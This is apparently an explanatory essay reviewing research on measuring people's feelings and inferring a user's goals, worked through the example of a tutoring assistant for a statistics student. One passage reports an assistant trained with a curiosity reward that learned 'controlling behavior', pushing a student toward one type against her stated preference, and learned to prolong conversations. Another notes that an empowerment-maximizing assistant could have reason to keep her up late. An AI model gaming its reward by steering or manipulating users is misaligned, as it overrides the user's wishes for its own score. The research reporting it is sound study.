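| | 0–10 min | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | 30–40 min | Total (rating × minutes) | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
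| Stops after the hardest problem | 4 | 6 | 8 | – | 180 | 8 |
| Adds ten minutes of dull, easier problems | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 220 | 6 |

The longer session contains all the discomfort of the shorter one plus ten more unpleasant minutes. The rule predicts that she will still remember the longer session as less unpleasant, because it ended more mildly.

Kahneman and colleagues describe evidence for this pattern from patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged their total pain. The average of peak and end discomfort correlated with that judgment at 0.67, while the length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, correlated at only 0.03.

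A randomized trial with 682 patients tested the rule. For half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the moments before it. Patients in this group rated the whole procedure significantly better than the other patients did.

Such memories also influence choices. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in the same cold water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 while it warmed to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 percent chose the longer one. Among the 21 people whose pain had clearly declined during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose it. Most participants correctly answered a question about how long the trials had lasted, so they remembered the duration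 but didn't take it into account.

These episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. An hour of statistics differs in all three respects, so the rule may fit it less well. Still, the rule gives an assistant reason to treat the student's end-of-session rating as better evidence of whether she will want to come back than of how much discomfort she felt. Kahneman and colleagues suggest improving later judgments by asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

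When people look back over longer periods, their present mood affects what they remember. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) used surveys that followed the same people for years. In the German survey, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, 11,056 people rated their life satisfaction every year from 2006 to 2016, then picked the line graph that best matched their decade. Across the surveys, happy people remembered more improvement than their earlier ratings showed, while unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. Similarly, if the student is in a good mood in June, she may report that statistics has become more fun since March even if her ratings in March were just as high.

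### A model of happiness from moment to moment

Ratings in the moment have their own pattern. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The model predicts the rating after trial t as

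$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value, or average payoff, of the gamble, if she chose that instead. RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual payoff minus the expected one. The weights w measure how strongly each term affects her, and w₀ is her baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of earlier trials. It averaged 0.61, so an event five trials back had 0.61⁵, or about 8 percent, of the influence of one that had just happened.

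All three weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expectations. The model accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Participants earned an average of £28.51 during the task, but their happiness didn't rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The pattern also held in a phone version with 18,420 players. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and others, listed in FORRT's atlas of replication studies, mostly confirmed the results.

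In the student's case, for example, suppose a solved problem has a payoff of 1 and a failure has a payoff of 0, with invented weights of w₂ = 4 and w₃ = 8.

| Her chance of solving it, which she knows | Effect if she solves it | Effect if she fails | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.2 | 4 × 0.2 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.4 | 4 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.9 = −3.6 | 3.6 |

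Solving the hard problem makes her happier than solving the easy one, but she fails it so often that hard problems improve her mood less on average. An assistant that tracks her chances of solving each problem could use such a calculation to estimate how she feels between the times it asks her. It would need some of her ratings to set the weights. When Rutledge and colleagues used weights from the original experiment to predict people's ratings in the other experiments, the fit was clearly worse, though still useful.

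The example assumes that solving a problem affects happiness the way money does. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (Chew, Blain and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for this. Its 33 participants chose between two boxes for money, then steered a cursor past barriers to reach the box. Hitting a barrier cost nothing, but average happiness was 63.5 out of 100 after a clean run and 60.0 after a collision. Happiness differed by about as much between the high-paying box (63.8) and the low-paying one (59.5). Adding skilled performance to a model based on money alone raised the share of variation it explained from 19 to 26 percent.

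The fitted weights show how much a person's happiness depends on unpaid success compared with pay, and this balance varied considerably between participants. An assistant could estimate similar weights for solving a problem alone and for finishing the exercise, without asking the student to compare the two.

The kind of surprise also matters. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a learning game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its likelihood. Players' happiness responded to surprises about whether an option paid off, which helped them learn which option to choose, but not to surprises about the amount. A model of the student's evening might therefore work better if it used surprises that teach her something rather than points or badges. However, nobody in these studies was learning statistics, and the studies' model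 covers general happiness, not calm or boredom.

### Ratings and later actions

Happiness has no unit of measurement, so one may doubt that a rating of 7 out of 10 means anything. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether such ratings predict what people do. Using about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia, they compared people's satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health in one year with whether they changed jobs, moved, separated or went into the hospital the next year.

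In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than income, education, family size and other economic and social variables combined. Most of the margins were small. For German couples, the rating model explained 15.4 percent of the variation in separations and the other model 15.1 percent. The chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, which would be surprising if people picked their numbers carelessly.

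This is good evidence that ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that they measure experience. Someone who already plans to leave a job may rate it lower for that reason. The man with the toasters would fail the same test even if he described every shock accurately, because his reports would not predict which toaster he used. Kaiser and Oswald also studied satisfaction with parts of life over a year, which is quite different from how an hour of statistics feels.

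### Stretching the scale

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) accept that people can rank their feelings but question averaging the ratings. If the student rates ten evenings with hints and ten with worked solutions, their doubt applies to the average for each set.

| | Not enjoyable | Fairly enjoyable | Very enjoyable | Average if coded 1, 2, 3 | Average if coded 1, 2, 4 |
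|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Worked solutions | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Worked solutions score higher if the steps between answers are equal, but hints score higher if the step from "fairly" to "very" is twice as large as the step below it. Both codings preserve the order of her answers, and the answers give no reason to prefer either coding.

Assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group doesn't solve the problem, as Bond and Lang show in an appendix. Let two groups have means μ₁ > μ₂ and variances σ₁² < σ₂². If we stretch the upper end of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with e^{ch}, a group's average becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which also depends on its variance. The groups change places once

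$$c > \frac{2(\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

With means of 1.0 and 0.9 and variances of 1.0 and 1.5, that happens at c = 0.4. The resulting distribution of happiness would be much less lopsided than that of US income. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller variance, stretching the lower end of the scale has the same effect. The ranking is certain to hold only if the variances are exactly equal. Bond and Lang reversed nine prominent findings this way, including the claim that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer.

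One reply is to compare medians, because their order doesn't depend on the distances between ratings. The student's median evening is "not enjoyable" with hints and "fairly enjoyable" with worked solutions. But a median ignores how good her four best evenings were. Total utility is a sum, so calculating it requires the distances between ratings, which the unknown function v represents in Kahneman and colleagues' formula.

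Another reply is to find out how people space the numbers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to place the eleven numbers along a line, as far apart as they had meant them to be. The researchers measured unevenness as

$$C = \frac{\text{SD of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible SD of the gaps}}$$

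where SD is the standard deviation. C is 0 for equal gaps and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the checks on attention and comprehension, so most people use the scale unevenly, but only mildly. Other methods gave mostly similar or lower figures.

In the student's table, the two kinds of evening tie when the upper step is 1.5 times the lower one (C = 0.2). The result could therefore reverse for someone whose steps are only slightly more uneven than average, so an assistant shouldn't rely on it. Coding the answers as 1, 2 and 4 gives C = 0.33, about twice the average.

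Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 73 published papers on wellbeing. A plausible amount of stretching could reverse the sign of about 25 percent of the results, and unlimited stretching could reverse about 60 percent. Precise estimates were much harder to reverse. Ratios, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, were fragile even when signs were not. So an assistant can be more confident that the student prefers quiet evenings to rushed ones than that she enjoys them twice as much.

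### People who use the same scale differently

Even if everyone spaces the numbers evenly, one person's 70 may be another's 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured such differences with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. For example, they asked people to rate how dark a circle looked from 0 to 100. Setting random error aside, a person's answers fit a straight line:

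$$\text{rating} = \text{shift} + \text{stretch} \times \text{common rating}$$

Someone with a high shift gives high numbers to everything, and someone with a high stretch uses more of the scale. Among 3,358 respondents, about three fifths of the differences in scale use appeared across different kinds of questions. After Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for scale use and random error, the variation between people in reported wellbeing fell by more than half.

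An assistant avoids much of this problem by comparing the student only with herself. A constant shift cancels when the assistant subtracts one evening's rating from another's, and a constant stretch doesn't change which rating is higher. But over a median gap of seven weeks, only about half of the variation in people's shifts persisted, compared with nearly 90 percent for stretches, so two evenings in the same week are easier to compare than one in March and one in June.

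People may also reinterpret the scale as their circumstances improve. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, correct for this by combining people's current ratings with their ratings of the past. They conclude that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the uncorrected ratings suggested otherwise. In slides on the same work, they treat changes in how people interpret the scale as negligible over two weeks.

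### Knowing how one feels and knowing why

All these methods rely on people having some access to their own feelings. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, raises the best-known doubts about this. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

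The shoppers could have been right about which pair they liked even though they didn't know why they chose it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more about their current sensations and emotions than observers do. If the student says she is bored because statistics is dull, her report is better evidence that she is bored than that statistics is the cause. The cause may instead be the late hour or a badly worded exercise. The assistant can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and asking again how she feels.

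The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people often misjudge even their current experience. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He looks inward and sincerely denies it, but she may be right. Many of his other cases concern subtle features of experience, such as how much detail a mental image contains or how clear things look at the edge of vision, so they give less reason to doubt someone who says that a shock hurt.

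The student is most likely to be wrong about mild feelings and about which word fits a feeling. She may call herself bored when she is anxious about the exam, or say she is fine because she hasn't noticed how tense she is. Asking about several specific feelings makes such mistakes easier to spot than asking only whether she is having a good time.

### One score or several

A trial of a wellbeing app gives another reason to ask about specific feelings. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to a waiting list or to Flourish, an app with an AI chatbot and short exercises. The trial ran for six weeks in autumn 2024. Students rated how well each of nine pleasant adjectives described them, and the researchers totalled the ratings overall and in groups of three.

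| | App, start | App, week 6 | Waiting list, start | Waiting list, week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine adjectives (0–36) | 18.93 | 19.38 | 18.48 | 17.21 |
| Calm, at ease, relaxed (0–12) | 5.72 | 6.28 | 5.54 | 5.44 |
| Happy, cheerful, pleased (0–12) | 7.24 | 7.25 | 7.03 | 6.51 |
| Full of pep, lively, energetic (0–12) | 5.97 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 5.26 |

Among students with the app, calm rose, but the total did not change significantly because the other two components stayed almost level and diluted the increase. At week 6, the total differed between the groups by a third of a standard deviation, mainly because it fell among students on the waiting list. An assistant with one user has no comparison group, so if it tracked only her total, it could conclude that nothing had happened.

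The evidence that the app caused the increase is moderate. Students knew whether they had the app, which may have affected their answers, and about a quarter of participants did not complete the final survey. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. The trial also found no significant effect on ratings of anxiety, depression or anger, so ratings of calm and anxiety are not interchangeable on these scales.

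If the student wants to feel calm before bed, the assistant should ask her whether she feels calm. A designer who adds together ratings of different feelings has decided how much each feeling counts, even if they all count equally.

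## Decide when to watch, when to test and when to ask

An assistant has to interrupt the student with a question to find out whether she feels calm. Inferring her reasons and reactions from what she types anyway would be more convenient, and a language model can try this without a predefined list of possible goals.

### What language models can read from a conversation

In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues collected the data needed to check such guesses. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes to work on each with one of 20 language models. While chatting, participants wrote notes, hidden from the models, on why they sent messages and how they reacted to the replies. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

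People left much of what they thought unsaid. A language model rated how well each message expressed its accompanying notes, on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22 for notes on the reason behind the message and 2.00 for notes on the reaction to the previous reply. The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages in the same conversations revealed 450. An assistant that waits for complaints would miss more than half of these cases.

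Three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to guess the notes. For reasons, each model was given the conversation up to that message, and for reactions, also the user's next message, if there was one. A different model scored each guess against the real note, again from 1 to 5, where 3 means a partial match that misses the core. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. Gemini scored highest on both, with 3.02 and 2.87.

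Jin and colleagues describe four bad misreadings, in which the models relied too much on the latest message. One person asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, then whether "it" was a must for a rider's licence. In their private note, they mentioned avoiding arrest and accidents, but GPT-5.4 guessed that they wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. Another person received a quick meal plan and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that they were partly dissatisfied, although they had privately called the plan "a really good answer". A third person asked for a three-day gym program, received a lot of nutrition advice as well, and then asked for a diet plan. Gemini inferred that they were satisfied, but they had complained about the advice in their note. The student's assistant could make the same mistakes if the student reads a worked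 solution and types only "next one".

The models predicted the user's next message better when they had the notes. Their predictions scored 30.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message, compared with 21.6 without notes. That is still low, even though the test used only notes that a language model had rated as informative. Prediction is hard partly because people don't voice every thought. One person learning the piano disliked the bullet points in a reply but never mentioned them, and a note about this made all three models' predictions worse.

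Jin and colleagues also report a 25.6-point gain in "alignment", meaning a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions. They trained the model on rewritten versions of replies that had dissatisfied people, with the rewrites addressing the complaints in the notes. Its style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5 to 48.1 percent. Training on replies rewritten using people's ordinary follow-up messages raised it to 43.6 percent, so the notes added 4.5 points. Arena-Hard also doesn't test whether a particular user got what she privately wanted.

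The notes are an imperfect standard for checking guesses about people's thoughts. Jin and colleagues warn that people who expect to record their thoughts may form clearer or more extreme intentions, because these are easier to write down. If so, thoughts in ordinary use could be even harder to guess. The notes also include only what people were aware of, and people doing ten-minute tasks for pay are unlikely to become exhausted or deeply curious.

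*Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) reports much higher scores. Its program uses a language model to generate up to three ways a person might interpret an event. The program rates 40 mental factors under each interpretation and carries moods and biases over to later events. On DynToM, a public benchmark about changing mental states, it answered 96.48 percent of 1,420 questions correctly, compared with 84.35 percent for the best ordinary language model. On RecToM, which asks what people in a conversation will do next, it answered 94.00 percent of 400 questions correctly, compared with 89.50 percent for the best ordinary model.

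In another test, the program scored 81.92 percent on people who hide their feelings or intentions. Wang and Tong made up the events for this test and scored the answers against a "reference psychological inference". For a different test, human annotators supplied the reference answers. These scores therefore measure agreement with an outsider's interpretation of a described person, while ThoughtTrace compares guesses with what real people wrote about themselves. Wang and Tong did not try their program on ThoughtTrace, so their results don't show that the problem Jin and colleagues found is solved.

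### Create a situation that reveals the goal

When the conversation reveals too little about a person's goal, an assistant can keep watching, create a situation in which people with different goals would act differently, or ask. Watching doesn't disturb the student, but it can take several evenings when the evidence is weak.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such a situation a critical decision point. To find one, they add up how much the likely actions differ between each pair of goals:

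$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(a \mid s,H),\ \bar\pi_j(a \mid s,H)\big)$$

Here π̄ᵢ gives the probability that a person with goal i takes each action a in situation s after history H. D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. The situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

If D is half the sum of the absolute differences, M is 0.10 for the student's "why" questions, which have probabilities of 55 and 45 percent under the two goals. Suppose the assistant instead puts a similar unsolved problem below a finished solution. If 70 percent of students who want to learn try it, and 10 percent of those who only want to finish do, M is 0.60. Trying the problem multiplies the odds that she wants to learn by 7, and ignoring it divides them by 3.

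Ghose and colleagues tested the idea with a robot that helps a person cook one of 30 meals without knowing which. The two take turns. Before each move, the robot simulates possible sequences of future moves and looks for one that is useful for many recipes and leads the person to make a choice that helps reveal the meal. It makes the first move in that sequence, watches what the person does and plans again. For example, if the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

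A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The robot's method added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for a method that puts more weight on gaining information and 11.0 for one that acts on its current best guess. The people in these tests were simulated, and the only human partner was one of the researchers, in two case studies. The method also assumes that the robot has a complete list of goals and that the person's goal stays the same throughout.

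The robot's moves were useful whatever the person was cooking, and an assistant's tests should be too. An extra problem below the solution barely inconveniences a student who only wants to finish. The assistant could also withhold the solution to see whether she protests, but that would inconvenience her just to get information. As with the "why" questions, a researcher would first have to measure the 70 and 10 percent figures.

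### Reward an assistant for learning about its user

A designer can also train a language model to discover for itself what to ask. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, treat the user's type as the hidden state of a POMDP. After each exchange, a separate language model estimates the probability p of each type from the conversation. The assistant receives its usual reward for a good conversation plus a curiosity reward for the increase in the probability of the true type u\*:

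$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

In the main test, the assistant taught simulated students, some of whom preferred hands-on activities while others preferred lectures or stories. Another language model compared each assistant trained with the curiosity reward to a baseline trained without it.

| What earns the extra reward | Judged more personalized than the baseline | Judged better as a conversation |
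|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of the true type | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 58% |
| Level of that probability, at every turn | 63% | 41% |

All three rewards made the assistant more personal, but only the logarithmic one also improved the conversation. Rewarding the level at every turn also taught the assistant to prolong conversations, since each extra turn earned more reward.

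Rewarding certainty instead of accuracy caused a worse problem, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". The assistant could earn the reward by making the student look like one particular type, so it kept insisting on hands-on activities even after a student said she preferred stories. The researchers attribute this partly to the ordinary reward, which didn't depend on the student's preferences. The accuracy-based rewards avoid the problem because they depend on the student's true type. But a designer knows the true type only if she wrote the user herself or has some other reliable record of it, and no such record exists for a real student's wish to understand.

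### Simulated users

Many of these results come from simulated users, who are easier to read than real people. Even Wan and colleagues' baseline guessed the student's type better than chance, mainly because the simulated students sometimes stated their preferences outright.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human behavior and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

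The simulators tended to be wordy and cooperative. Of the messages people wrote, 29 percent were short and 15 percent were polite, compared with 1 percent and 49 percent of those from GPT-4o, a widely used simulator. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and complain less when something went wrong. The assistant succeeded at 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators also gave overly generous ratings for how natural the assistant seemed and whether they would use it again.

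More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Telling one simulator about the known differences made some of its behavior more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin and colleagues suggest training simulators to predict people's private thoughts as well as their messages, which may help.

Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing a role, and customer service isn't tutoring, so the size of the gap may differ for students. Other research also finds differences between simulated and real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews several studies that found simulated users too predictable and cooperative, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that tests with simulated users give poor estimates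 of an assistant's performance. A further problem for inner-state goals is that a simulated student "wants to learn" because her instructions say so, and she is likely to mention it. An assistant that has practiced with her may never have encountered someone who is tired and slightly annoyed but too polite to say so.

### What a question is worth

An assistant needs a rule for when to ask. The cooking robot in Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asks when the entropy of its belief about the goal exceeds the current cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. From a set of candidate questions, the robot picks the one that should reduce its uncertainty most:

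$$\Delta H = H(\text{goal}) - E\,[\,H(\text{goal} \mid \text{answer})\,]$$

If a person may be making either oatmeal or a parfait, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question for a robot to ask, because either answer nearly determines which one it is. In 967 simulated sessions, asking roughly two questions per meal raised the share of moments when the robot's best guess was right from 57.5 percent to at least 75 percent.

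This rule depends only on how uncertain the robot is and ignores how much the answer matters. An assistant could be completely unsure which of two equally good explanations the student prefers, and it still shouldn't bother her by asking. The assistant can account for this by comparing the expected results of acting now and of asking first.

Suppose the assistant believes with probability b = 0.6 that she wants to learn and with probability 0.4 that she wants to finish. The right kind of help is worth 10 to her and the wrong kind 0. Asking her a question subtracts 1 from that value, and her answer is correct 80 percent of the time, since people can misjudge or misstate what they want. If the assistant acts now, it should help her learn, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it asks first and follows her answer, its help is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average.

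Following her answer makes sense here because the belief that she wants to learn rises to 0.48/0.56 = 0.86 if she says she wants to learn and falls to 0.12/0.44 = 0.27 if she says she wants to finish. The next table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Belief that she wants to learn | Value of acting now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
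| 0.8 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 |

If the assistant puts the probability b that she wants to learn at 0.9, it would help her learn whatever she answered, so asking would only lower the expected value by 1. The same is true if it is equally confident that she wants to finish. Acting now has an expected value of 10 × max(b, 1 − b). Asking is better only when this is less than 7, which means b is between 0.3 and 0.7.

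More generally, let q be the chance of a correct answer, c the cost of the question and G the difference in value between right and wrong help. Asking pays when

$$\max(b,\,1-b) < q - \frac{c}{G}$$

With the numbers above, the right side is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If her answers were correct only 60 percent of the time, it would be 0.5, and no belief would justify asking. No belief would justify asking either if the right help were worth only 3 more than the wrong kind. If one answer will guide the help on five problems, G is 50 and the right side rises to 0.78, as long as her goal doesn't change in the meantime.

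We can value the extra unsolved problem in the same way. At b = 0.6, there is a 42 percent chance that she wants to learn and tries it, and a 36 percent chance that she wants to finish and ignores it. In both cases the assistant chooses the right help for later problems, so it is right 78 percent of the time, and the test is worth 7.8 before subtracting its burden on her. The question is worth 8 before the same subtraction, so the test is the better choice if its burden is less than 0.8.

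When a mistake is easy to undo, the assistant may not need to ask a question. Suppose a hint is still worth 7 to a student who wants to finish, because she can click once more for the solution, while a solution is worth nothing to a student who wanted to work it out. At b = 0.6, giving the hint is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. Even if she says she wants to finish, the hint is still slightly better than the solution (7.8 against 7.3), because her answer may be wrong. Her answer wouldn't change what the assistant does, so it should give the hint without asking.

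### Costs that are hard to put into the sum

A fixed cost of 1 assumes that all interruptions are equally harmful, but a question does more harm when the student is absorbed in her work. If she wants to enjoy the hour, interrupting her may spoil the enjoyment the assistant was trying to provide. Questions can also be tiresome. One person in *ThoughtTrace* who wanted help with anxiety got a question at the end of every reply and eventually asked why the assistant kept asking questions instead of offering solutions. An assistant should therefore save its questions for natural breaks, such as the end of a problem.

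A question can also change the state it is about. "Are you getting tired?" may draw the student's attention to tiredness she had been ignoring, which may make it harder for her to continue. Jin and colleagues expect the same kind of effect from making people record their thoughts, though they did not measure its size. "Hint or solution?" is safer because it is about the kind of help she wants and doesn't suggest a feeling.

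Her answers may also be private. A student who admits that she is exhausted and hates the course might not want her university to keep a record of it. Jin and colleagues removed names and contact details from their data, and they rule out using it to manipulate or monitor people through inferred mental states. Silent inference also puts privacy at risk, in one way more than asking does, because a person can decline to answer a question but may not know that a program is guessing. An assistant can limit both risks by keeping only what it needs to help, such as "prefers hints tonight", and deleting it afterward.

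### Help without inferring the goal

An assistant that can't infer the goal and doesn't want to ask can try to keep the person's options open. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, which researchers call her empowerment. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They measure empowerment by how much the person's present action a reveals about a later state s⁺:

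$$\mathcal{E} = E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

I is the mutual information. If the student presses each of two buttons half the time, it is 1 bit when the buttons lead to different pages and 0 when they lead to the same page. The assistant learns from experience to estimate I and act to keep it high, without a model of what she wants.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and reward for a person who makes softmax choices. If J is her average reward over all goals she might have, then

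$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where e is about 2.72. Higher empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for J. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that she can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It covers the average over those goals, so a person with one particular goal may still do badly.

In a simulated kitchen, the assistant passed ingredients to a program trained to imitate human players, rather than to a real person. In a cramped room, the team scored 91 points, compared with 39 when the assistant tried to infer the player's reward and 69 when it moved at random. In this room, acting on a poor guess about the goal was worse than not guessing. The lead over reward inference was smaller in two other layouts, at 72 points to 60 and 8.4 to 6.0.

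For the student's assistant, this supports offering a hint with the solution behind a button, which leaves both options open while the assistant is unsure which she wants. The approach fails when someone's goal involves giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on vacation. An assistant should not discourage them for that reason. Some people also prefer not to have an option, like Norma, who wished someone else would divide the money.

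Going to bed is a similar case, because once the student closes her laptop, she can do almost nothing more with the exercise tonight. An assistant that counted only tonight's options would have a reason to keep her up. If it counted tomorrow's options too and included her tiredness in the state, sleep might score well, because a rested student can do more. But Myers and colleagues assume that the assistant and the person see the same state, and the assistant can't see how tired she is. It would have to estimate that from her behavior or ask her.

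## Combine reports with choices when they disagree

The student's answers to the assistant's questions may conflict with her choices. She may say she wants to understand paired data, yet open the full solution within a minute on most evenings. The assistant could trust only her choices or only her words.

One reason to trust her choices over her words is that she has to live with what she chooses. Saying she wants to learn commits her to nothing, and she may say it because it sounds better. Economists have usually given choices priority for such reasons, and because what people say may not predict what they do. If an assistant keeps withholding solutions because of something she said in September, it may be acting on a wish she never held strongly.

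The case for trusting reports is that people often choose quickly, out of habit, or from whatever is on the screen, while a report gives them time to reflect. Reports can also cover things that choices don't reveal, such as how it felt to have to choose.

### Choosing a job that one expects to enjoy less

Benjamin and others found in 2012 that people do not always choose the option they expect to be best for their wellbeing. But the choices in that study and similar ones were mostly hypothetical or had very small stakes. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, therefore studied a real, high-stakes choice. They surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train for the next three to seven years. Students think about this ranking for months, and the matching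 system gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences.

The students reported how they had ranked their top four programs. They then ranked the same programs by how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be in each, and by where each would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated every program on nine features, such as location, prestige and stress. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much weight each feature had in the students' choices and in their expected wellbeing.

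The two sets of weights had the same signs but differed considerably in size. Prestige and the wishes of the student's partner counted for more in choices than in expected wellbeing, while social life counted for less. Life satisfaction and the ladder matched the choices more closely than happiness did. An index of several wellbeing questions, weighted to predict the choices as well as possible, was no more reliable overall than life satisfaction alone.

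When the researchers compared only two programs at a time, participants often chose the one they expected to bring them greater wellbeing. The student's ratings could therefore help an assistant guess which of two evenings she would choose, but they would be a poor guide to how much sleep she would give up for a better grade.

### Mistakes, lapses and other goals

A person who picks the less pleasant option may have misjudged how it would feel. She may have judged correctly but been unable to resist it. Or she may have wanted something other than pleasure.

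The first two explanations are unlikely for the residency study's results. The study compared students' choices with the wellbeing they expected at the time, so a wrong forecast would affect both. A lapse of self-control is also unlikely to last through months of deliberation. Most plausibly, the students cared about prestige and their partners for reasons beyond their own happiness.

The student's habit of opening solutions could have any of these causes, and each calls for different help. If she overestimates how much she learns from solutions, the assistant can show her how she did on later problems she tried without help. If she opens them on impulse and regrets it, she might like the option to set a delay in advance. If she cares more about finishing tonight, there is nothing to correct.

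The assistant can look for a misjudgment by asking what she expects from a solution and comparing her answer with what she reports afterward. It can look for a lapse by comparing what she picks a day ahead with what she picks on the day. The second comparison is less conclusive, because she may have a good reason to change her mind, such as being more tired than she expected.

### Evidence from news and social media feeds

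Social media companies have tested trusting people's choices on a huge scale. They rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which includes likes, replies and time spent looking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared such a ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in mixed order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

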